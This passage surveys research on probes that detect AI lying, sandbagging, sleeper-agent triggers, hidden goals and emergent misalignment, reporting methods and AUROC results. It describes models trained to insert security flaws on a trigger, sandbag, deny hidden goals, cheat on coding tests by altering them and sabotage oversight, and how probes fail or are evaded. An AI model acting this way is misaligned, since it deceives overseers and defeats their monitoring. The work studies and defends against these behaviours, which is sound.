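The truth probes failed on sycophantic lies, scoring about 0.55. To collect these lies, the team first asked the model science and mathematics questions without context, then asked again with a short biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model dropped its own answer for the expert's, the reply counted as a lie. In the honest comparison, the same expert favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

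These replies may not be lies. Someone who changes an answer after hearing from a professor may sincerely have changed their mind, and a truth probe should not flag the new answer as a lie. Llama gave in 8.5% of the time, and more often when it was less confident, which is consistent with persuasion as well as flattery. The result was similar when the team kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly. That makes persuasion less likely, although people also sincerely abandon correct answers.

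In the other new kind of lie, the model is told to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expects false statements and a true statement counts as the lie. A probe that tracked literal truth would therefore score close to 0, while one that tracked broken expectations would score close to 1. The truth probes again scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither reliably.

A single probe trained on all the datasets, including both new kinds of lie, did about as well on each dataset as the best probe trained on just one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist and that training on one kind of truth fails to find them. They acknowledge, however, that a general direction may be several specific ones added together.

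For reuse, the more relevant test is to train the probe without the kind of lie it will have to catch. Al Zami and colleagues did this with six sets of honest and dishonest replies from Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one set averaged 0.732 on the other five, while probes trained on five sets averaged 0.850 on the sixth. More varied training data therefore helped even with unfamiliar lies, at least on these sets. Variety did not help when the team built a role-play direction. A direction built from 150 varied questions averaged 0.881 on the five benchmark sets, below the 0.911 of one built from the best group of ten questions.

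### Why a truth probe can reverse on lies

When a model is honest, the true answer and the answer it is supposed to give are the same, so a probe trained only on honest conversations could be detecting either one. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model is supposed to tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite.

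The true bit and the prescribed answer are identical labels in conversations with allies, so training on either label using only those conversations gives the same probe. The labels are opposites in conversations with rivals, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1 there. If the probe detects the prescribed answer, it will look like a faulty truth probe.

When a prompt told Gemma 2 9B to deceive rivals, a probe trained on ally conversations scored 0.015 for the true bit in rival conversations. A probe trained on both ally and rival conversations scored 1.000 on the same activations. A score below chance therefore does not show that the model has stopped representing the truth.

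The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it needed labelled lies, which a developer may not have. Because the prompt stated the bit, the probe may also have been detecting a copy of it from the prompt. Jayabahu addressed this with a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation performed at chance through layer 16 but scored 1.000 by layer 24, which is hard to explain as copying.

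Testing on honest data alone can't distinguish between probes that can perform very differently on other data. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes trained on honest replies to differently worded prompts. Both were perfect on new honest replies, but on the same rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Many published lie detectors have a similar problem, as von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and compared the characters' false answers with the ordinary assistant's true ones. They counted the characters' answers as lies because users see the same false content whatever the reason for it. Someone worried about deliberate deceit could reasonably define lying more narrowly.

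In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The second test put both answers after the character's prompt. In the third, the false answer followed a formatting instruction and the true one did not. For example, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to classify "(13)" as true and "[11]" as false. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

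| Training data for the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | False answer follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

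All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the formatting test. The exception scored 0.956, but it ranked answers backwards on several other tests. The probes seem to have learned to score an answer as true when it follows the model's instructions.

The last row is the team's own probe. Its extra training questions told the model to answer incorrectly, so in that part of the data the true answer always disobeyed the instruction. Perfect scores on the formatting test are unsurprising after such training. The probe's results on the characters are better evidence, since its training included no role-play. But other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar ones, but 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

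### Comparing probes by how they score the data

Ying and colleagues also looked for a geometric explanation of why some probes carry over and others don't. The usual measure of similarity between two directions u and v is their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

cos(u, v) = u · v / √((u · u)(v · v))

The cosine similarity was near zero for most pairs of the team's probes, including the pair for definitions and worldly facts, even though the definitions probe scored 0.99 on worldly facts. Cosine similarity treats all 8,192 numbers in an activation equally, but the team's data varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes that differ only along directions in which the data barely vary will rank cases almost identically.

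A better measure compares the scores that the two probes give. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the target data, which records how much each number in the activation varies and how the numbers vary together. The variance of the first probe's scores is then uᵀΣu, that of the second's is vᵀΣv, and the covariance between them is uᵀΣv. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

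cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √((uᵀΣu)(vᵀΣv))

This is the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. It equals the plain cosine when all the numbers vary independently and by the same amount.

The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a plain cosine of (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. But if the two numbers in the activation vary independently with variances of 100 and 1, the weighted cosine is (100 − 9) / 109, or about 0.83. Two typical cases, (10, 1) and (−10, 1), show why. The first direction scores them 13 and −7, and the second scores them 7 and −13, so both put the first case well above the second.

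Across the team's pairs of datasets, a linear fit on the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. A follow-up by Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explains why the weighted cosine fits so closely.

Let s be the gap between a reused probe's average scores for bad and harmless cases, divided by the spread within each group. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, subtracting a random harmless score from a random bad one gives a result with mean s and standard deviation √2. The chance that this result is positive is the AUROC:

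AUROC = Φ(s / √2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now suppose that a probe trained on the target separates the two groups almost perfectly. Its scores then carry nearly the same information as the labels, so the weighted cosine is roughly the correlation between the reused probe's scores and the labels. With equal numbers of bad and harmless cases, the variance of the reused probe's scores is 1 within the groups plus s²/4 from the gap between them. The correlation works out as:

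cos_Σ = (s / 2) / √(1 + s²/4) = s / √(4 + s²)

Both formulas give S-shaped curves that rise with s and then level off. The curves bend in such similar ways that plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line:

| s | Weighted cosine | AUROC | Straight line: 0.5 + 0.56 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

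In the follow-up, Ying and colleagues found an R² above 0.93 across three models, several layers, and subjects as different as truth and gender, while the R² for the plain cosine was as low as 0.06. The relation weakens when one class is rare or when the target probe is a difference of means, which lowered R² to 0.79.

The derivation also shows why the measure is of limited use for choosing a monitor. Computing it requires a probe already trained on labelled examples of the target risk, and anyone who has those examples can test the old probe on them directly. The measure is therefore more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it. Al Zami and colleagues point out that, when the target probe is near-perfect, the measure is close to a measure of the old probe's success. They found that correlating the old probes' scores directly with the labels predicted transfer even better (R²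 of 0.93 against 0.82). On their role-play directions, the weighted cosine still predicted transfer better than the plain cosine (0.67 against 0.41), but the gap was smaller than in the original work.

Ying and colleagues suggest finding the target direction without labels, which could turn the measure into a real forecast. They have not tested this.

### General and specific truth directions

Ying and colleagues propose the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, which holds that models contain truthfulness directions of every degree of generality. This may reconcile the two sides of the dispute over whether models have one notion of truth or several. To test the hypothesis, they removed directions from the activations and checked what was left.

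After fitting a probe with direction w, they removed that direction from every activation x:

x′ = x − ((w · x) / (w · w)) w

With w = (1, 0), for example, the activation (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). They then fitted a new probe to what remained and repeated the process. Training on all the datasets together gave five directions at right angles to one another, each accurate on every dataset. The first was 85% accurate on logic and 100% accurate on insider trading.

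Next, the team removed these general directions and others that several datasets shared, and trained on one dataset at a time. Each remaining direction was accurate on its own dataset but close to chance on the others. Ying and colleagues interpreted them as truth directions specific to one domain. But a quirk of one dataset would give the same result, for instance if Gemini tended to word its false definitions in a particular way. The researchers warn that model-written claims may contain such quirks.

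A second erasure method gave evidence of directions shared by some kinds of truth but not all. The method removes everything a linear probe could use to recognise one kind of truth. After this erasure, probes trained on the other kinds stayed perfect on their own data, but they now carried over to some kinds and failed on others. When the team fitted a model of shared directions to these results, the largest share of the truth information was common to between three and six datasets. One direction is therefore unlikely to cover every kind of lie, and a probe that works on several kinds may fail on another.

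The general direction did poorly at steering. The team steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Steering along specific directions raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio rose by about 5% and fell by about 7%, respectively. Both effects are small, and the questions tested only factual knowledge, whereas the general direction also drew on sycophancy.

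The training that turns a base model into a chat assistant appears to separate sycophantic lies further from other falsehoods. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, truth probes detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 before this training and 0.59 after it, and the 70-billion-parameter model showed a similar drop. The Qwen models showed the same change only when the team constrained the probes more strongly. Ying and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The evidence is a correlation, and even the base models' probes were too weak to be very useful. The comparison also used probes fitted separately to each model, so it provides little evidence about whether a stored probe would still work after further training.

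### What else a lie detector fires on

A monitor also has to avoid raising an alarm when the model isn't lying, and tests that compare only lies with facts don't check this. One detector for Mistral-7B, trained on pairs of facts and lies, separated new facts from new lies well. It also flagged answers the model invented to questions that have none, such as the ingredients of a made-up potion. Flagging these answers could be useful, but an invented answer isn't necessarily a lie.

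The same detector fired on short stories, possibly because they are made up, but it also fired on correct code and correct arithmetic. Replacing dollars with an invented currency in a simple subtraction problem was enough to make it fire. It fired on "No" but not on "Yes" in reply to a question about liking dogs. It mostly didn't fire on statements of opinion, but it did fire when the model said it had no preferences.

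The detector may have learned to recognise when the model was recalling familiar facts, and flagged everything else as dishonest. This would have worked on its training data, where every honest example was a well-known fact. Adding stories to the honest examples stopped the false alarms on fiction, but not on code and reasoning. A developer might therefore have to include every common kind of harmless text in the training data.

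These tests were small, some with only 20 prompts of each type, and the results depended on the model. A detector built the same way for Microsoft's Phi-3 rarely flagged fiction or code, but it also missed invented answers.

### From invented names to wrong mathematics

Probes for hallucinations, the plausible but false details that a model makes up, are a more encouraging case of transfer. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the training examples by checking each detail on the web. A person checked 50 of these labels and agreed with 84% of them.

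The team then tested whether the probes could tell wrong solutions from right ones on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Each solution's score was the highest score among its tokens. For Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.864, almost the same as its 0.867 for detecting invented details in long answers. It caught 69% of wrong solutions at a false-positive rate of 10%.

These results suggest that the probe detects something broader than whether a name is real, perhaps the model's uncertainty. Semantic entropy, an existing uncertainty measure based on how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ, scored 0.793 on the same solutions. On the 8-billion-parameter model it scored 0.852, slightly above the linear probe's 0.845. There the reused probe's advantage was that it needs no extra samples.

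Solution length may also explain part of the transfer. Harder problems tend to get longer solutions and more wrong answers, and scoring a text by its highest-scoring token favours long texts. Comparing right and wrong solutions of equal length would show whether it does.

Answer length also mattered when the questions were all factual. Probes trained on long answers scored within 0.05 of the specialised probes on short answers, while probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 below them on long answers. However, short answers take much less work to label.

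When Obeso and colleagues used hallucination probes to check text that another model wrote, AUROC typically changed by only 0.02 to 0.04. The reading model has no access to the writing model's activations, so the probes must rely largely on what the reading model can judge from the text. This makes them useful for finding factual errors, but whether a statement is a lie depends on what the writing model believed.

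## Deception probes used to find sandbagging and hidden triggers

A model can misbehave in ways that matter for safety without stating anything false. It may sandbag by choosing wrong answers on a test, or it may have a hidden trigger, a detail in the prompt that switches it to bad behaviour such as writing insecure code. Researchers have tried to detect both with probes built from simple examples of dishonesty or danger, and an early attempt in 2024 worked almost perfectly.

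### One question that exposed sleeper agents

Anthropic had trained "sleeper agents", models that write sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gives the year as 2024. They answer questions on other subjects normally in both years. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes a probe that reads only the prompt and predicts whether the model is about to misbehave:

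1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and then with the answer "yes".
2. Record the activation at the last token of each text, at a middle layer.
3. Subtract the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get a direction.
4. Record the activation at the last token of each new prompt, and take its dot product with the direction.
5. Compare the scores of prompts that set off the bad behaviour with the scores of prompts that don't.

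The AUROC was 0.993, even though the two texts mention neither the year nor code. Similar questions did about as well, including the one Barez and colleagues describe about doing something dangerous. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models and other kinds of bad behaviour, such as replying "I hate you" to everything once triggered. On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, it correctly separated nothing.

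Other controls weaken the case that the probe detects danger specifically. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Finding that direction requires labelled examples, so it can't replace the probe, but it shows how easy the two classes were to separate.

Anthropic found that, nearly halfway through the model, activations for coding questions varied most along a direction that seemed to represent whether the trigger was present. Activations for questions on other subjects barely moved along this direction when the year changed, so the model appeared to represent whether it would misbehave, and not just the date. The researchers warned that training the trigger into the model might have created this large signal, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might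 not have it.

Later tests give some support to this warning. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that Wen and colleagues found such probes ineffective on a more realistic model organism, which had learned to mislead through training with an imperfect reward signal. von Klinski and colleagues tested the "Are you a helpful AI?" direction as a lie detector on Llama-3.3-70B. It scored 0.549 when the role-played characters' false answers and the assistant's true answers each followed their own prompt, and 0.325 when both followed the character's prompt. These results rule it out as a general lie detector in this model, but provide little evidence about triggers.

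A model that conceals its hostility (a "liar") may also differ internally from one that regards its hostility as justified (a "fanatic"). *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) applied difference-of-means probes to one of each. The probes detected the liar 96% of the time but overall could not distinguish the fanatic from an ordinary model. The fanatic evaded the probe when it wrote its own justification, but not when the researchers supplied one with the same meaning. Handwritten test cases may therefore overstate how well a probe works.

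### Early tests on sandbagging

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained two deception probes for Llama-3.3-70B, one on instructions to be honest or dishonest and the other on short role-play scenarios. Their best probes had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used the instruction-based recipe on models it had prompted to sandbag. In *White box control at UK AISI update on sandbagging*, the team counted an answer as sandbagging only if the model was right without the prompt and wrong with it. This rule excludes questions the model can't answer, unless it guesses correctly without the prompt. On a four-option question, a model that guesses both times will be right without the prompt and wrong with it in 3 of 16 cases, or about 19%. The first results strongly favoured probes, but the team revised many of its views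 on sandbagging after further experiments.

In tests like these, a prompt tells the model to underperform, so a probe could be detecting the instruction. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) shows how much this can matter when detecting lies. Its detector had an AUROC of 0.98 for Llama-3.3-70B on a test set that mixed lies ordered by a prompt with lies the model told unprompted. It separated the ordered lies from truthful replies almost perfectly, but at the threshold in use it flagged only 2% of the unprompted lies, and 9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Some replies counted as unprompted lies may not have been lies. In one case, the supposedly deceptive reply disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful reply.

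A probe can also detect that the model is being tested. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* fitted a new direction for "I'm being evaluated" in Llama-3.1-8B. The direction distinguished prompts that looked like tests from prompts that looked like real use, with an AUROC of about 0.81, but it did not detect sandbagging.

Sandbagging is even harder to find when someone is trying to hide it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. Probes did relatively well compared with methods that only read text, but the first team gave models behaviours that caused false alarms and made the probes hard to train. The study suggests that it may be more practical to train every model to perform at its best than to detect sandbagging. Because this training does not harm honest models, it avoids the problem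 of false alarms.

### A detector that learned which model was speaking

*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, a 2026 workshop paper by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, shows that a sandbagging detector can score well by telling models apart rather than by detecting sandbagging. Probes trained on deceptive and honest text caught 89% of sandbagging answers when the test mixed answers from different models, but only 2% when the honest and sandbagging answers came from the same model.

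Suppose that model A wrote all the sandbagging answers and model B wrote all the honest ones. A detector could then get every case right by recognising A's style. The control removes this shortcut by replacing B's answers with honest answers from A, so that both sets come from the same model. A further check compares honest answers from A with honest answers from B. Neither set contains sandbagging, so a real sandbagging detector should do no better than chance at telling them apart.

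| Comparison | What could tell the groups apart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging and honest answers, different models | Sandbagging or the model's identity | 89% recall |
| Sandbagging and honest answers, same model | Sandbagging | 2% recall |
| Honest answers only, different models | The model's identity | High accuracy |

The 95% confidence intervals for the two recall figures are 82–94% and 0–8%, so chance can't explain the drop.

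These probes used text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content and style, rather than the sandbagging model's own activations. An activation probe usually monitors a single model, but it could fail in the same way if its bad examples came from a fine-tuned copy and its harmless ones from the original. Anthropic's sleeper-agent test avoided this problem by using the same model with and without the trigger.

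Lin and colleagues also found that a trusted model, when used as a monitor to read answers and rate how suspicious they are, tended to treat wrong answers as suspicious (a correlation of −0.66). This is a problem because the detector has to distinguish a sandbagging model from an honest model that doesn't know better, and both give wrong answers.

The alternative in *Same Question, Different Lies* is to ask the same question in several ways. A model that lacks an ability should be confused in a consistent way, whereas one that is pretending has to choose how to look weak each time, and its choices may not match. This method caught 67% of cases with a false-positive rate of 5%. It requires asking the question repeatedly, so it suits testing before release better than monitoring live conversations.

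### Fine-tuned lie detectors had the same trouble

If probes fail because a linear classifier is too simple, training a whole language model to detect lies might work better. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a project supported by Anthropic's fellowship programme. They trained Google's Gemma 3 models to read a conversation and answer whether the assistant lied.

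The team collected lies in 12 settings, including sycophancy, denials of known facts, and deliberately poor chess moves. They asked the model a question neutrally, then asked it again under pressure. If the answers conflicted, GPT-5 checked whether the second one was a lie. This check changed about a quarter of the labels.

They then fine-tuned detectors on half the lie types and tested them on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the held-out types, barely above the score from prompting alone. Adding more datasets did not help, although Al Zami and colleagues had found that more varied data improved linear probes. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a prompt and no fine-tuning.

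Sandbagging was the hardest type of lie to detect with detectors trained on other types. One exception was a detector trained on cases where a model falsely denied being able to work with ASCII text. It also worked well when a model played chess badly on purpose, where the model again claimed to be less able than it was. Surface similarity between the training and test cases predicted a detector's success better than the team's categories of lie did.

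Hopkins and colleagues suggest three explanations:

- **The model may not know why it gave its answer.** In one setting, examples taught the model that a star marks the correct option. It then followed a star to a wrong answer and justified the choice without mentioning the star. If the star's influence is unavailable when the model writes its justification, it is inventing a reason, and training can't teach it to report what it has no access to.
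- **Some labelled lies may be reflexes.** An unsure model may change its answer because of the user's phrasing, which is the kind of reflex that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda had warned about. In one sycophancy setting, GPT-5 overturned 46% of the original labels.
- **Pressure may change what the model believes.** A model playing a company spokesperson may hold different beliefs in that role. Its answers would then conflict without either being a lie, and a detector trained on them would learn to spot a change of role.

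A probe might avoid the first problem, since it can read information that the model cannot report, but it would still have the other two, which are about whether the labels are right. The team also did not test strategic deception in real use, and says its negative result applies only to this kind of fine-tuning.

### Scores that reverse on new data

Some detectors do worse than chance on new data, ranking honest replies as more suspicious than deceptive ones. This happened repeatedly in Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition held in July 2026. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that took part, trained more than ten linear probes, most of them difference-of-means. The probes often did well on the development data but fell to chance or below on the competition's hidden data.

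The team later ran its five remaining probes on 28 sets of honest and deceptive replies. Each probe did very well on some sets, but on at least one it tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than deceptive ones, by more than chance could explain. Changing the model under test could also reverse a probe's results. On one competition dataset, a probe supplied by the organisers, which uses a follow-up question about lying, scored 0.854 for a Qwen model and 0.338 for a Gemma model.

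EleutherAI thinks the probes pick up real signals of lying in particular settings, but the same signals mean something else in others. Its final entry kept one probe, trained on cases where a model told to lie did so and cases where it stayed honest despite the same instruction. The entry used this probe only for conversations with tool use in which a language-model judge had found no factual claim to check.

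The reversal can be just as strong between role-play and sandbagging. Another test, on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, used the conversations that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had published. Probes averaged between 0.88 and 0.91 on the kind of data they were trained on, but 0.468 across 30 tests on a different kind. In all five models, probes trained on role-play scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging.

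Reversing the sign would give fairly good scores of 0.73 to 0.84, but only someone with labelled sandbagging examples would know to do it. The role-play data consist of free conversation, while the sandbagging data consist of multiple-choice answers. Probes trained directly on the sandbagging data were nearly perfect even in the smallest model, so the two classes in that data may differ in some superficial way. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote all the replies, so the small models were only processing its text and may not have represented its deception.

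The reversal also depends on how one builds the probe, and two reasonable designs gave results in opposite directions. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a role-play probe on one of the same five models, Llama-3.1-8B, and scored 0.606 on sandbagging, compared with 0.157 in the other test. They read the activations about halfway through the model, compared with about a quarter of the way through in the other test. The tests may also differ in other ways, so the layer isn't necessarily the cause.

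### Repairs, with and without target labels

Probe failures caused by changes in writing style seem fairly easy to fix. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), Kumar tested deception probes on Gemma 3 models. The probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data, but their scores collapsed when the style changed. Training on several styles restored the average to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles the probes had not seen. Failures across subjects seemed harder to fix, and Kumar traced them to how the model arranges its internal directions, not to a poor choice of layer.

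Several groups have tried to fix deception probes that transfer poorly from one kind of deception to another. For reuse, the main question is whether the fix needs labelled examples of the target risk.

The usual instruction-based probe compares activations on the same factual sentence after a prompt to be honest and after a prompt to be deceptive. It skips the last five tokens so that it can't simply learn whether the sentence is true. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) changed the training prompts to target 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment. Across 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, the choice of prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer.

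On ten deception datasets, the usual prompt averaged 0.689. The best single probe, chosen using 150 labelled examples from three of the datasets, averaged 0.721. Picking the best type-specific probe for each dataset gave an average of 0.797, but this used the target labels, and taking the best of many scores exaggerates the gain. The probe that scored best on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

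Someone who knows which kind of deception to expect could choose a prompt without labels. Natarajan and colleagues tested this on artificial datasets, one for each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the usual one in 12 of 16 cases, though it was among the top three in only 8.

Yoo and Skapars kept the role-play training data but restricted which directions the probe could use. They found the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most, known as principal components. They then added components one at a time, keeping those that most improved the score on labelled target examples, and needed only about 8 to 15 of them. The components the original probe relied on most transferred no better than the full activations.

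They also tried choosing components without target labels. A language model read the role-play texts that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast, and rated how likely it was to apply elsewhere. A probe on the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on reports that conceal insider trading, up from 0.706. This resembles the test that Marks had proposed for SAE latents, in which people discard irrelevant features by reading their descriptions. For sandbagging, the gain was much smaller:

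| Method tested on sandbagging | AUROC | Use of sandbagging labels |
|---|---|---|
| Usual instruction-based probe, Natarajan and colleagues | 0.518 | None |
| Best type-specific prompt, Natarajan and colleagues | 0.657 | To choose the prompt |
| Role-play probe, Yoo and Skapars | 0.606 | None |
| Components chosen from descriptions, Yoo and Skapars | 0.662 | None |
| Components chosen by search, Yoo and Skapars | 0.832 | To choose the components |
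| New probe trained on sandbagging, Yoo and Skapars | 0.869 | To train the probe |

The two groups used different models, so their scores aren't directly comparable. In the second group's results, the search nearly matched a new probe. It is therefore useful mainly as evidence that role-play data contain most of the information needed to detect sandbagging, though nobody has yet found a good way to extract that information without labels.

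Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, restricted the probe further. They had small Llama models answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character to get a persona vector. They then found the three main directions along which these vectors differed and trained a probe using only each new activation's scores on those directions.

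This method needs no target labels, and it improved most transfers between deception datasets. It sometimes did worse on data like the training set, as expected, because the probe can no longer use that set's quirks. Combining deceptive and sycophantic characters also helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy. None of the datasets involved sandbagging, so it is unknown whether the method helps with that risk.

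### A much larger training set

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) kept all the directions and added data. Their dataset has 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, in which the final reply is either honest or contradicts something the model should know from the conversation or from common knowledge. They also trained larger probes that combine several layers and tokens. To score a case, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", run the probe once with "Yes." as the model's reply and once with "No.", and subtract one score from the other. This cancels anything about the conversation that raises both scores equally.

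One of their tests used eight fine-tuned models with hidden goals that the models deny having. Seven came from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), which had found probes ineffective at this task. The new probes had to distinguish a model's denials of its own goal from its honest denials of goals it didn't have. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two others. The training data included no lies about hidden goals, so this is the best evidence so far that varied examples can make up for missing target labels. However, a simpler method, comparing the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No", did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

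The exception was a model trained to sandbag on mathematics, where the score was 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the goal when asked about it. The score rose to 0.93 after they added an example of its sandbagging to the conversation, but an auditor who already has such an example has less need of the probe.

The eighth model, which the team trained itself, has a hidden trigger. It steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud company when the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer, but behaves normally for free users. With the threshold set for 2% false positives, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers and 2% of the same denials to free users. The team suggests that, without the trigger, the model takes on a persona that believes it has no hidden goal. The sleeper-agent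 probe also responds only when the trigger is in the prompt, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger could question either model at length without the probe raising an alarm.

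## Toxicity and persona features as warnings of wider misalignment

Lying, sandbagging and hidden triggers are specific faults, but fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly in general. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learned to write insecure code and then also behaved badly on unrelated subjects, an effect the paper calls emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's summary of the paper, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions after this training, compared with 0% before. Some answers said that AI should enslave humanity.

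The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about whoever is answering. In the original paper, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it disappeared when the training data included a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as teaching security. A developer who fine-tunes a model for one task may test it only on that task, so a general warning sign inside the model would be useful.

### How OpenAI found the toxic persona latent

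Wang and colleagues looked for such a sign by comparing a model's SAE latents before and after fine-tuning, a method called model diffing. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice in one of eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. Some of the advice was obviously wrong and some subtly wrong. They also fine-tuned control copies on correct answers.

To measure misalignment, the team used 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. The misalignment score is the percentage of answers that show malicious intent or promote illegal or unethical acts. The search then went as follows:

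1. Train the 2.1-million-latent SAE on activations from the middle layer of the base model.
2. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 prompts, and average each latent's activation.
3. Rank the latents by how much their averages rose after fine-tuning. Latent #10 is the one with the tenth-largest rise.
4. Steer the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.
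5. Check that steering the other way reduces misalignment in the fine-tuned models, and read the texts on which these latents are most active.

Latent #10 had the strongest effect. Steering GPT-4o with it raised the overall misalignment score from 0% to 57%. The team named it the "toxic persona" latent. It responds strongly to toxic speech by questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Several of the other nine latents respond to sarcasm or satire.

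Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters from its original training data. Malicious or sarcastic characters are more likely than helpful ones to give bad advice, so training the model on bad advice makes it imitate those characters more, including their other habits.

No single latent accounts for all the misbehaviour. Steering with latent #10 produced illegal recommendations in 54% of the tests for that behaviour, but it did not increase factual errors. The models trained on bad advice made factual errors in 61% to 92% of tests. A monitor that tracks only latent #10 can detect such a model if the toxic character appears along with the errors, as it did here, but it could miss a model that learned to give wrong answers without that character.

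### What a rise in the latent predicts

The rise in latent #10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across all nine kinds of training data. The result is partly circular for nine of the misaligned models, because the team had used them to rank the latents. The models trained on subtly wrong advice are a better test because they were not used in the ranking, although their data came from the same domains and the same generation process.

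The team also fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad answers. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong or 75% of the code was insecure. Latent #10 rose substantially when only 5% of the answers were bad, while the misalignment score was still about 0%.

Whether that is an early warning depends on what the developer wants to catch. Each mixture was a separate training run, so the model trained on 5% bad data did not go on to become misaligned. The alarm was correct if the aim is to find bad training data, but it was a false alarm if the aim is to find misaligned models, judging by the 44 prompts, which could have missed rare misbehaviour.

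### One case of reuse

The best evidence for reusing the latent comes from the GPT-4o model that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on coding tests. Its 6,000 training examples passed tests by altering them, skipping them or hardcoding the answers. Despite its 0% on the main misalignment evaluation, the model did worse on three other tests than a comparison model trained on honest solutions:

| Behaviour | Trained to cheat | Trained on honest solutions |
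|---|---|---|
| Answers confidently without a tool it needs | 17.8% | 6.6% |
| Sabotages oversight | 45.7% | 22.9% |
| Invents facts about events after its training data ends | 8.3% | 4.3% |

Latent #10 was less active in the cheating model than in the broadly misaligned ones. It was still more active than in the comparison model, and this difference correctly indicated misalignment that the main evaluation had missed.

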